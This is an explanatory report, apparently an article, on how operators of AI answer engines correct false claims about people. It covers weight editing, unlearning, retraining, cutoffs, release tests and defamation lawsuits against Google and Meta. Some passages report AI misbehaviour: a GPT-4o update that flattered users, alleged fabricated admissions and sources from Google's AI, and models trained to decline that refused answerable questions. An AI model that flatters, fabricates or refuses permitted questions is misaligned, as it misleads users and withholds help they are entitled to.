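Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. According to the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues, SERAC sends rewritten facts through a separate set of weights, and its developers tested it with up to 75 edits. WISE also stores new facts in added weights. An operator could switch off the added weights without changing the original model. But the system has to decide for every question whether the stored correction applies, and it can miss an indirectly worded question such as "Does the boss of that Leeds window company have a record?"

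### Four tests for "X was never convicted"

Researchers judge an edit much as they judge a correction note. The usual measures are efficacy (whether the model answers the direct question correctly), generalisation (whether it also answers rewordings correctly) and locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same). Portability measures whether it correctly answers questions that depend on the edited fact.

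Suppose the edit is meant to make the model state that the director of Quellmere Windows was never convicted.

| Measure | Test question | Result wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Has the director of Quellmere Windows been convicted of fraud? | No |
| Generalisation | Does the person who runs Quellmere Windows have a criminal record? | No |
| Locality | Was the director of Quellmere Glazing in Cork convicted? | Yes, as before |
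| Portability | Which directors of window firms have fraud convictions? | A list without the director of Quellmere Windows |

The last question starts from the crime and asks for the person, so an edit that works only from the person to the crime could easily fail it. A cautious customer might also ask this question.

CounterFact counts an edit as effective if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. For example, an edit meant to replace "convicted" with "never convicted" passes if "convicted" has a probability of 1% and "never convicted" has 2%, even if "facing trial" has 40%.

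### Why a denial is harder than a replacement

An edit with ROME or its successors requires a subject, a relation and a new answer. If a model gives the wrong town for Quellmere's head office, the operator can replace it with the right one. But the correct reply to "How much did the regulator fine Quellmere in 2022?" is that there was no fine, so the operator has no true amount to substitute for the false £80,000. An edit that inserts "nothing" after "The regulator fined Quellmere" may not change the model's answer to "Why did the regulator fine Quellmere?"

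The operator may also lack the evidence for a denial. A court record can show that the convicted director in Cork is a different person, but not that the director of Quellmere Windows has never had a conviction anywhere. Saying only that they are different people is safer, but it's longer and harder to reduce to a single new answer.

Editing a model with a well-founded denial can make it state the claim being denied. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods on four datasets, with 2,000 edits per dataset. In one example, a model gives French as the mother tongue of the actor Danielle Darrieux. The researchers edited models with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". On the CounterFact dataset, Llama 3 8B gave the denied answer, such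 as English for Darrieux, 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the method. Across all four datasets, the range was 34% to 92%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these edits tie the subject's name to the target word and make little use of the words in between. If so, editing a model with the sentence "Quellmere's director is not a fraudster" could teach it to complete "Quellmere's director is" with "a fraudster". The operator would do better with a target that omits the accusation, such as "No" in reply to a direct question.

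But that may not carry over to other questions. Liu and colleagues also gave edited models the new fact as a complete sentence and asked whether it was true. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B completed the sentence with the new answer 93.4% of the time after MEMIT edits, but judged the same sentence correctly only 37.3% of the time. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Many questions about an accusation are yes-or-no questions, so this gap is a serious problem for Quellmere.

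Making more edits with negated sentences doesn't seem to help much. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 negated facts. The edited models became slightly better at judging negated text, but on one test set they became worse at judging ordinary text.

### Removing a claim without replacing it

Machine unlearning doesn't require a new answer, so it might be a better match for an invented fine. One basic method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted text to make it less probable. The operator supplies examples to forget and examples to keep. For the false conviction, the examples to keep should include accurate statements about the Cork director.

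The model's replacement for the forgotten claim is less predictable. The model could give no figure for the fine, invent a different one, or reply that it doesn't know whether Quellmere's director has a conviction. That last reply doesn't repeat the false claim, but it still casts suspicion on the director.

*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared four unlearning methods with five editing methods on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Some methods of both kinds, including gradient ascent, ROME and MEMIT, ruined the model. Editing tended to do better with facts from a model's original training, while basic unlearning tended to do better with facts from later, smaller rounds of training. A falsehood about Quellmere that the model picked up from old web pages would come from the original training, which slightly favours editing. But a method can hide a claim without removing it. In the *Leak@k* experiments,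 models that seemed to have forgotten information when tested once still produced it when questioned repeatedly.

### What happens under realistic tests

Published success rates for editing were often close to 100% until researchers changed how they scored the answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,249 ordinary questions with known answers, found the ones each model got wrong, and used six methods to edit in the right answers. This is close to an operator's task because the edits corrected real mistakes. Each edit started from the original model, so damage from earlier edits could not accumulate. After editing, Llama 2 7B correctly answered on average 38.5% of the questions it had previously got wrong, while earlier papers had reported around 96%. Among the methods, ROME reached 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and WISE 21.6%.

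The older tests made success too easy. At each step, they gave the model the correct words so far, so a mistake could not affect the words that followed. They also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, letting the answer run to its natural end lowered the success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%, with other conditions unchanged. In one case, the model gave the correct answer, "April 1st", but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". Under the older tests, "never convicted" would count as correct even if the model went on to write "until 2021".

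The results were far worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another. A constrained form of fine-tuning reached 40.5%, but the other methods averaged 9.3%. The edits also disrupted unrelated answers. GRACE, which keeps its changes in an external module, left unrelated answers intact but gave the corrected answer only about 2% of the time. In a separate run with 100 edits in five batches, each new batch weakened the corrections from earlier ones. Quellmere's correction could therefore stop working after later edits about other people.

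AlphaEdit, which Yang and colleagues didn't test, holds up better over long sequences. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated its original experiments, got nearly the same success rates, and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Long runs of edits also made the models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests. Results varied on newer models. But these experiments mostly used the easier scoring, which compares the probabilities of two answers.

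*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test, in which the models wrote free-form answers and a larger model judged their meaning. After a full sequence of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit scored 69.5% on the edited questions and 55.5% on rewordings, while ROME fell almost to zero. AlphaEdit is therefore an improvement, but about three in ten corrections would still fail on the direct question.

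Correcting false claims about one person may take several edits, for instance to deny a conviction, a prison sentence and a ban on running companies. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested repeated edits with RoSE, a method for inserting several facts about the same subject. RoSE's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. One complaint would seldom need that many edits, but an operator handling complaints about many subjects would quickly pass 40.

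### Connected facts and contrary evidence

A corrected answer is of limited use if the model's other output still reflects the old claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). They gave the model indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. After AlphaEdit edits, the model often reproduced one part or consequence of the inserted fact but failed to apply it consistently. Training on 40,000 generated documents about the fact worked much better, but that is a form of fine-tuning.

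For Quellmere, the equivalent failure would be a model that denies the conviction when asked directly, then advises a customer not to pay a deposit because of the director's history. An edit can also change more than intended. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL describe the physicist Pierre Curie as working in medicine, the model also credited him with the first vaccine, a claim nobody had inserted. An edit about a living person could also produce a new falsehood, and that person would have to send a second notice.

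Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are even harder to edit. Ren and colleagues tested a small one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These are its scores, in percent, after a sequence of edits.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
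| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR doesn't change the model's weights. It finds the relevant update in a separate store and supplies it with the question, and it beat every weight-editing method in the comparison. Locality scores were low throughout, including the unedited model's 15.5%. SCR did not measurably reduce that score, while AlphaEdit roughly halved it.

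The edited models could begin an answer correctly and then return to the old fact as they reasoned. Some made up an explanation to connect the old fact with the new one. In one example from *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), the edit named Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, and the model's reasoning cast doubt on the name. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that also process images. When the inserted fact conflicted with the picture, the model's written reasoning contradicted the fact even though the edit was correctly in place.

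Many of these edits inserted falsehoods that contradicted accurate information the models had already learned. As with correction notes, a true statement about a little-known firm might be easier to introduce.

Retrieved pages can also undo an edit. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B and then gave it the old and new answers as multiple-choice options. The unedited model picked the new answer 33.7% of the time, and the model edited with AlphaEdit picked it 79.4%. A model edited with another method, RLEdit, wrote the new answer to 72.5% of questions but picked it from the options for only 41.9%.

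When Gu and colleagues then added text that supported the old answer, the AlphaEdit model's share of new answers fell to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0% under the same conditions. An answer engine that retrieves the old insolvency article supplies this kind of text, so an edit would do little until the publisher corrected the page or the operator excluded it. An invented fine is a better candidate for editing because no page supports it at first, though that changes if a blogger quotes it.

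Reversing an edit is also unreliable. Gu and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new answers with different ones, then edited the first set back in. The AlphaEdit model picked the restored answers 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first edit. An operator that accepts a false notice should therefore restore a saved copy of the weights instead of making a counter-edit, even though this also removes any later edits.

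### Seconds to compute, longer to validate

The calculation is fast. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), MEMIT took about nine hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J (3.2 seconds per edit) and 3.6 hours to make the same number to a LLaMA model (1.3 seconds per edit). Both models are small, and the largest deployed models would take longer.

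Ren and colleagues compared how long each method took to apply an edit and to answer a question afterwards. Editing the weights took longer than adding text to an external store, but it didn't slow down the answers. Neither figure includes the time to check whether the edited model is fit for release.

If the operator collects 300 varied answers for each of the four measures, a person spending 30 seconds on each of the 1,200 answers would need about 10 hours to mark them. A language model could mark them in minutes, with people checking a sample. Edits can also damage general abilities and safety behaviour, so the operator has to repeat its broader tests before release.

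Earlier corrections need checking again too, because a new edit can weaken them. If the operator makes 100 edits one at a time and checks every correction so far with 300 answers after each edit, it needs

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,515,000 answers.

If it makes the same 100 edits in one batch and checks once, it needs 30,000. MEMIT also did best in the tests by Yang and colleagues when it handled all the edits together, though it still succeeded less than 30% of the time with 1,000 edits. But a weekly batch could delay the response to a notice by seven days, even though the change takes only a few seconds to compute.

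### Evidence of use in deployed services

None of these papers documents an operator editing weights to correct a claim in a deployed answer engine. The experiments used open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B. Two of Yang's co-authors worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, but their paper reports no use in Baidu's products. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude that poor performance in ordinary text generation greatly limits the practical value of most editing methods, and propose a further round of training after the edit.

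An operator could be editing its models without disclosing it. But OpenAI's position in the Norwegian case, as noyb reported it, suggests the company was not offering such edits to complainants at the time.

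## What does retraining correct, and how long does it take?

Operators release retrained models every few weeks or months, and each release can change what an answer engine states about Quellmere Windows. Retraining can mean building a new base model, training an existing model further on newer text, or post-training, in which examples and scores shape how the model answers. Post-training gives the operator the most control over a single claim. The results of the other two methods depend largely on what the web contained when the operator collected the training data.

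### How a correction enters the weights

A base model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, so a correction has to be in that text. The rewritten insolvency article has to be online when the crawler visits, pass the filters that discard poor pages, and outweigh any copies of the old version. The operator can help by deleting the false versions before training. Searching the data for "Quellmere" would find most of them, but would miss a forum post about "that Leeds window firm that went bust". It would also return every accurate page about the company, so a person or a language model has to sort the results.

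Continued training starts from weights that may already contain the false claim. If they do, the same corrected article has to override what the model learned, and one article may not be enough.

An operator doesn't need to find the source of an error to correct it through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. The model then writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. An operator could add several hundred questions about Quellmere with correct answers to the first step, or add a signal to the second that lowers the score of any response matching an entry in its register of false claims. The claim may still be in the weights afterwards, as happened with unlearning in the *Leak@k* experiments.

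These updates can come less than two weeks apart. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and again on 16 March, the second time mainly to improve its tone. The second update could in principle have included a correction to a false claim.

### What operators test before a release

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, has experienced staff try the model, checks for safety problems and tests it with a small number of users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had gone through these checks but flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Some staff had noticed that the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instruction late on Sunday and began restoring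 the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tests for invented facts, but it had used them mainly to track progress, so a poor result didn't directly stop a launch. After the April failure, it promised to treat invented facts as a possible reason to block a launch. The safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) cover harmful content, tone and unjustified refusals, but not false claims about people.

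Better average accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct answer about Quellmere. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an update four weeks after that model's launch. On financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. If 10% of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers had contained an error, about 3% of the updated model's would, and an answer repeating the invented £80,000 fine could be among them. The update applied only to ordinary chats, and OpenAI left the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in its Work and Codex products unchanged.

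### From training cutoff to release

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data is supposed to contain nothing new. OpenAI gives its cutoffs in *GPT-5.6 Luna*, *GPT-6 Astra* and *Compare models*, and endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support, lists the release dates. Anthropic gives both dates for its Claude models in *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. The Google cutoffs come from the Gemini 3.8 card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The Google release dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, but these may instead be the dates when the company last updated the cards. Where an operator gives only a month for the cutoff, the gap between cutoff and release is measured from the end of that month.

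| Operator | Model | Training cutoff | Release | Gap in months | Days since the operator's release in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 | – |
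| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 | 84 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 4 | 23 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 | 20 |

A new release doesn't always have newer training data. The three Gemini models came out within 43 days and have the same cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

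If the insolvency story ran in 2024 and the publisher corrected it on 22 March 2026, the first OpenAI model in the table that could have been trained on the correction is GPT-6 Astra, released 165 days later. If the publisher had corrected the story on 17 February, the day after the GPT-5.6 cutoff, the wait would have been 198 days. The wait would have been 126 days even if the correction had come on the day of GPT-6 Astra's April cutoff.

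Many users would wait even longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-5.6 Luna is the default for free users, while paying users can choose GPT-6 or GPT-6.2. So in early December 2026, more than eight months after the correction, the free version of ChatGPT still ran on a model with a February cutoff. Paying users who reach a usage limit may also be switched to a different model. A test on the newest model therefore doesn't show that the other models have stopped repeating the claim.

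Other companies' products can keep using an old model for years. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but endoflife.date lists it as available to developers until January 2027.

Operators don't rely on retraining when a model's answers need to include new information immediately. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The model's training data ended in January, so Anthropic put the facts in a notice in the model's instructions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the notice, which states that it is Claude's only source of information about these events.

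### Why the cutoff date can mislead

A model with a recent training cutoff may still give an older account of a particular company. Google uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in AI Mode and gives its cutoff as March 2026. The model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, states that the model's knowledge of some subjects may stop at January 2025, 14 months earlier. Google gives the same January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the same family. This would make sense if Google had continued training an older model on newer text about some subjects, but the card does not explain the gap.

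*Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a source, the date that its knowledge of the source reflects, often differed sharply from the cutoff the developer reported. One cause was that new releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained many old pages. The other was trouble with deduplication, the removal of repeated text from the training data. If a newspaper corrects one sentence in an article, the new page is almost identical to the old one. Deduplication software may keep the old page and discard the corrected one, or it may keep both, in which case the model learns from the error as well as the correction.

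The gap can be large even for a model's general knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with questions about dated events. Its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021, so Quellmere's owner would learn little by asking. The model declined to answer 32.2% of questions about events after September 2023, up from 5.9% for earlier events, and attempted the rest with little basis for answering.

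### Why a claim can survive new training data

The simplest reason retraining can fail to correct a false claim is that uncorrected copies remain online. If 40 sites carried the insolvency story and only 10 corrected it, the next training set could contain 30 false versions and 10 true ones. Deduplication would remove some identical copies but not paraphrased ones.

A merger or an invention can survive even if every page in the training data is accurate. A new model can confuse the two Quellmere firms just as the old one did. With inventions, the difficulty is how many facts are missing from the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyses this with an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. Take N statements at random from some source. Let GT be the share that appear exactly once, and let M be the chance that the next statement from the same source is one that has not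 appeared at all. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N).

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements about fines on small firms and 2,000 of them appear only once. GT is 20%, and with γ at 5% the right-hand side is about 5%, so M is between 15% and 25%. Roughly one in five further statements of this kind would be new to the model. If people ask about fines in the same proportions, a model that always answers has to guess about one time in five. Deleting false pages doesn't reduce this guessing, because it adds none of the missing facts. The formula assumes that the statements are drawn independently, but web pages copy one another, so the 20% is only a rough guide.

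Earlier AI answers can make an invented claim harder to remove. The next base model may learn about the £80,000 fine from the blog post that quoted it. The operator would therefore have to search each new training set for the claims in its register, including those that had no source when it registered them.

### How a new model can bring an error back

A post-training correction does not carry over to a new base model unless the operator trains on the same examples again. Edits to the old model's weights do not carry over either, and the false articles may still be in the training data. Robby Starbuck, an American activist who sued Google, alleges that false answers about him continued after Google's chatbot Bard became Gemini.

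Going back to an old model has the same risk. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because its monitoring had flagged more problem content. If the withdrawn version had contained Quellmere's correction, the accusation could have returned for a reason unrelated to Quellmere.

A change of model can also expose a false claim that web search had been hiding, because a new model that searches less often will answer more questions from its weights. According to noyb, web search had hidden the error in the Norwegian man's case. The customer may not have chosen the change. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

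A regression test, which software companies use to check that a new version hasn't brought back an old fault, would catch many of these cases. The operator would ask each candidate model varied questions about every registered claim and compare the answers with the register. Testing 1,000 claims with 300 answers each would produce 300,000 answers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens. If a question takes 50 tokens and an answer 300, the whole test would cost about $930 at those prices, not counting marking, web searches or extended reasoning. An operator would pay less to run its own model, so cost is a weak reason to skip the test.

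A test for registered claims should include the lowest reasoning setting and a higher one. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest setting because most people use the model that way, but some edited models returned to the old fact as they reasoned.

The test would show if the fraud accusation had returned, or if the new model no longer mentioned the real conviction in Cork. It would miss a new confusion between Quellmere and a third firm, because nobody would have registered that claim yet. A failed entry needn't delay the release, because the operator can launch the model with a filter or correction note turned on for that claim.

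### Training a model to decline

An operator can also train its model to admit when it doesn't know, which could prevent invented claims that no one has reported. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, the developers prepared training examples by generating factual questions from public sources, keeping the answers where public information could settle the question, and replacing the other answers with "I don't know". A model then attempted each question four times, and the developers kept both valid answers and valid refusals for training.

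Models seem worst at declining to answer when the subject is little known, which is also when they most need to. *HalluHard* (2026) compared questions about invented artworks and research papers with questions about real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to decline when the item didn't exist. The suggested reason is that the training data contains enough about a real but obscure item for the model to attempt an answer, but not enough for it to get the answer right. Quellmere Windows, with a directory entry and a handful of reviews, would be in the same position.

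*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches to abstention with the open model Qwen3-14B on general-knowledge questions. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, brought no consistent gain. A separate component trained to decide which answers to release did better than a filter based on the model's own confidence. On one question set, TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

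The new component clearly helps users, but it helps the subjects of false claims less. Out of 1,000 questions, the confidence filter would release about 202 answers, 46 of them wrong, while the new component would release 309, 45 of them wrong. Users would get over 100 more correct answers, but the number of false ones would barely change. An operator could reduce the false answers with a stricter threshold, but would also lose some correct ones. On a second question set, NQ-Open, the component scored worse than if it had refused every question, because the scoring penalised mistakes.

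Models trained to decline can also become too cautious. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave 1,000 questions to models that could draw on retrieved pages as well as their own knowledge. The smaller of two models trained with a method called Trust-Align declined 395 answerable questions. The model it was built from got 43.2% of those right, so the training lost about 171 correct answers. The larger one declined 401 answerable questions, and the model it was built from got 52.4% of those right. Both were about as accurate as their original models on the questions they attempted. A customer who asked such a model about Quellmere would be less likely to read about an invented fine, but also less likely to find out whether the firm fits fire doors.

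## What happened after people told operators that an answer was false?

Lawsuits are the main public record of how operators respond to a notice, because they record when letters, replies and false answers appeared. Six recent disputes provide at least some of those dates. Two Munich publishers, the author James Keene, the activist Robby Starbuck, the solar company Wolf River and the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac each took Google to court, and Starbuck also sued Meta. Only the Munich court has made findings about the answers themselves. In the other five disputes, most of the dates come from whoever sued, and no court has tested them.

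### The Munich publishers

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publishing house's online shop, together with "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps. It also named the publishing house's subsidiary, GeraMond. On 26 January, the same search produced a different text that repeated much the same accusation and added that the shop billed people on the basis of phone calls that had never happened.

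The engine had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. LG München I accepted that both Overviews had appeared and that the publishers had no connection with those companies. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers, so a Google employee could have found the mismatch by opening that page.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to a web form. They resubmitted the complaint through the form, apparently also that day. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced an Overview that was similar in its main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the notice, Google asked for more information.

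Later versions of the Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. The judgment doesn't date the change, but Google used the new text in its defence, and the court held its hearing on 23 April. The claim therefore probably disappeared between 10 February and 23 April, 8 to 80 days after the notice.

It is also unclear why the text changed. Google told the court that a revision by machine learning had made the old text unavailable, which could mean a deliberate repair or the normal turnover of Overviews. In the Ahrefs analysis, successive Overviews kept almost the same meaning. An explicit warning not to confuse two companies is a bigger change, so a repair seems more likely, although the engine might have found a new page that made the distinction. The court found that Google had not compared the Overview with its sources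 even after the notices.

Google argued that the notice was inadequate because it had no way of knowing whether the publishers were connected with the other companies, and the lawyers had not explained why the remaining statements were untrue. It also produced real customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders. The publishers gave the court a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered nothing substantial to rebut it. An owner in Quellmere's position could attach a similar statement and both firms' company records to the first notice. This would take little effort and give the operator one less reason to write back three weeks later.

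The court granted a preliminary injunction on 28 May, 115 days after the notice. It banned eight statements about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary. It refused to ban two others, one because the publishers had not shown that it was false and the other because neither Overview contained it. The Overviews had probably been accurate on the main point for at least five weeks by then, so the order did not cause the correction. It was meant to stop the old text from returning, since Google had not given a binding promise to keep it out. Google has announced that it will appeal, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

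### James Keene

Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, filed an amended complaint against Google on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes, describes the complaint's allegations in *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

Keene alleges that between 24 and 30 May 2025, Google's answers said he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained nothing of the kind. Even a question about his net worth produced the reply that the name "refers to a criminal". He complained to Google on 27 May, 31 May and again after 27 June.

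Google allegedly apologised in private and blamed the statements on an unknown error by its AI. If so, someone at Google read a complaint and accepted that the answers were wrong. But "unknown error" suggests that nobody had found the cause, and without it Google could have suppressed the claim but would have struggled to correct it. The article does not date the apology or mention any change Google made.

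On 15 June 2026, 384 days after the first complaint, an Overview again stated that Keene was serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina. Later Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" on 8 July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on 27 September. On 28 September, another stated that he had received ten years in prison in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced weapons charges or was a kingpin. The objections to the last answer that the article describes concern the weapons, not the marijuana, so an operator that blocked the whole sentence might also remove accurate information.

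The delay in Keene's case depends on how broadly one defines the claim. The three murders appear in the listed answers only in May 2025, no more than three days after the first complaint. The life sentence appears until day 384, and some disputed statement about his criminal past appears until day 489. An operator would prefer the narrow definition, which lets it report a quick correction, while Keene would probably prefer the broad one. Most people who read the answers would see little difference between a man serving life for murder and one serving life for an unnamed crime.

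The answers that Bot Mutiny lists also leave a gap of almost a year, from late June 2025 to 15 June 2026. The claim about a life sentence may have kept appearing throughout that time, or Google may have removed it in the summer of 2025 before a new model or a change in the search results brought it back. The correction latency is the same in both cases because the claim had not stopped appearing for good. However, Google would have needed a repair in the first case and a regression test in the second.

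In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, allowed part of the case to continue. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when the article appeared in mid-October.

### Robby Starbuck

Starbuck gave Google more warnings than anyone else in these disputes, but it is unclear which false claims the warnings covered. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) set out Starbuck's allegations and assumed they were true, as a judge must when deciding whether a lawsuit can go ahead.

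On 13 December 2023 Starbuck complained on X that Google's chatbot Bard was making false statements about him, and asked Google to retract and correct them. One of the statements tied him to a well-known white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again on 22 February 2024, two weeks after Google combined Bard with Gemini. Two days later the employee wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned the day before.

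The first reply came within hours, but 73 days later there was still no sign of a correction. The Munich publishers similarly got a reply on the first day, but it only sent them to another form. An operator's reply time is easy to measure, but it is a poor substitute for how long the operator takes to correct an answer.

Starbuck next wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 false outputs after those letters. The first came on 14 August, two days after the second letter, and the last on 17 October, 78 days after the first letter. They include accusations of rape, stalking and abuse of a former wife who does not exist. The last was a claim that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

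Neither side gave the letters to the court, so Adams did not know which statements the letters identified. For example, the claim that Starbuck took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 appears in the list four times, on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August. If the July letter mentioned this claim, Google was still repeating it 27 days after receiving notice. If neither letter did, those four outputs don't show how quickly Google corrects a claim it has been told about. The claim about the shooting appears only on 17 October, and nothing in the list suggests that Starbuck could have reported it in July.

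The riot is the clearest example of one claim recurring. Many of the other outputs allege sexual misconduct, but with different accusers and details. A register of false claims would work poorly here, because somebody would have to notice each new invention and add an entry for it. An operator would do better to stop the model from producing any criminal accusation against this person unless a retrieved page supports it, or to block answers about him until the operator has found the cause.

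Separate failures can also be mistaken for one long delay. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the lawsuit as one about Bard, but all 22 outputs date from 2025, after Google had retired the Bard name. The last output came 674 days after the first post on X. None of the 22 repeats the link to a white supremacist that Starbuck reported in 2023, so they do not show that this claim lasted that long.

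Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the outputs and had not named anybody who was misled, but it does not argue that the outputs are true (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, Reuters). If Starbuck did push the tools towards these statements, the outputs show what the models could produce but are much weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would have read. He alleges that two people approached him in 2025 after seeing such claims, one of them a stranger who believed that he had joined the riot. He also alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. A language model doesn't normally have access to such a count, so the number may well be made up too.

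Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026, so Starbuck can now try to prove his allegations. The court has not found any of them to be true.

His earlier lawsuit, against Meta, also concerned the Capitol riot. He sued in April 2025 over a chatbot's claim that he had taken part, and the two sides settled about four months later, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Meta then made him an adviser on its AI. Neither account gives the date he first notified Meta or the date the chatbot stopped making the claim, so the correction time can't be calculated from them.

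The timing suggests that Google's version of the claim may have come from coverage of the Meta lawsuit. In the months before August 2025, reports on the suit put Starbuck's name next to the riot on many web pages, and an engine could have picked up the accusation without the denial. This is only a guess, and Starbuck alleges that the sources Google's AI cited were invented. But anyone who goes public about a false answer runs this risk.

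### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric (2025), a solar installer in Minnesota, states in its complaint that employees discovered around 2 September 2024 that Google was telling users the state's attorney general was suing the company. The attorney general had sued several solar companies and lenders, but never Wolf River. An Overview cited four web pages for the claim. Two were about the real lawsuit and did not mention Wolf River, and one was a customer review of the company, so this looks like another case of Google combining information about different companies.

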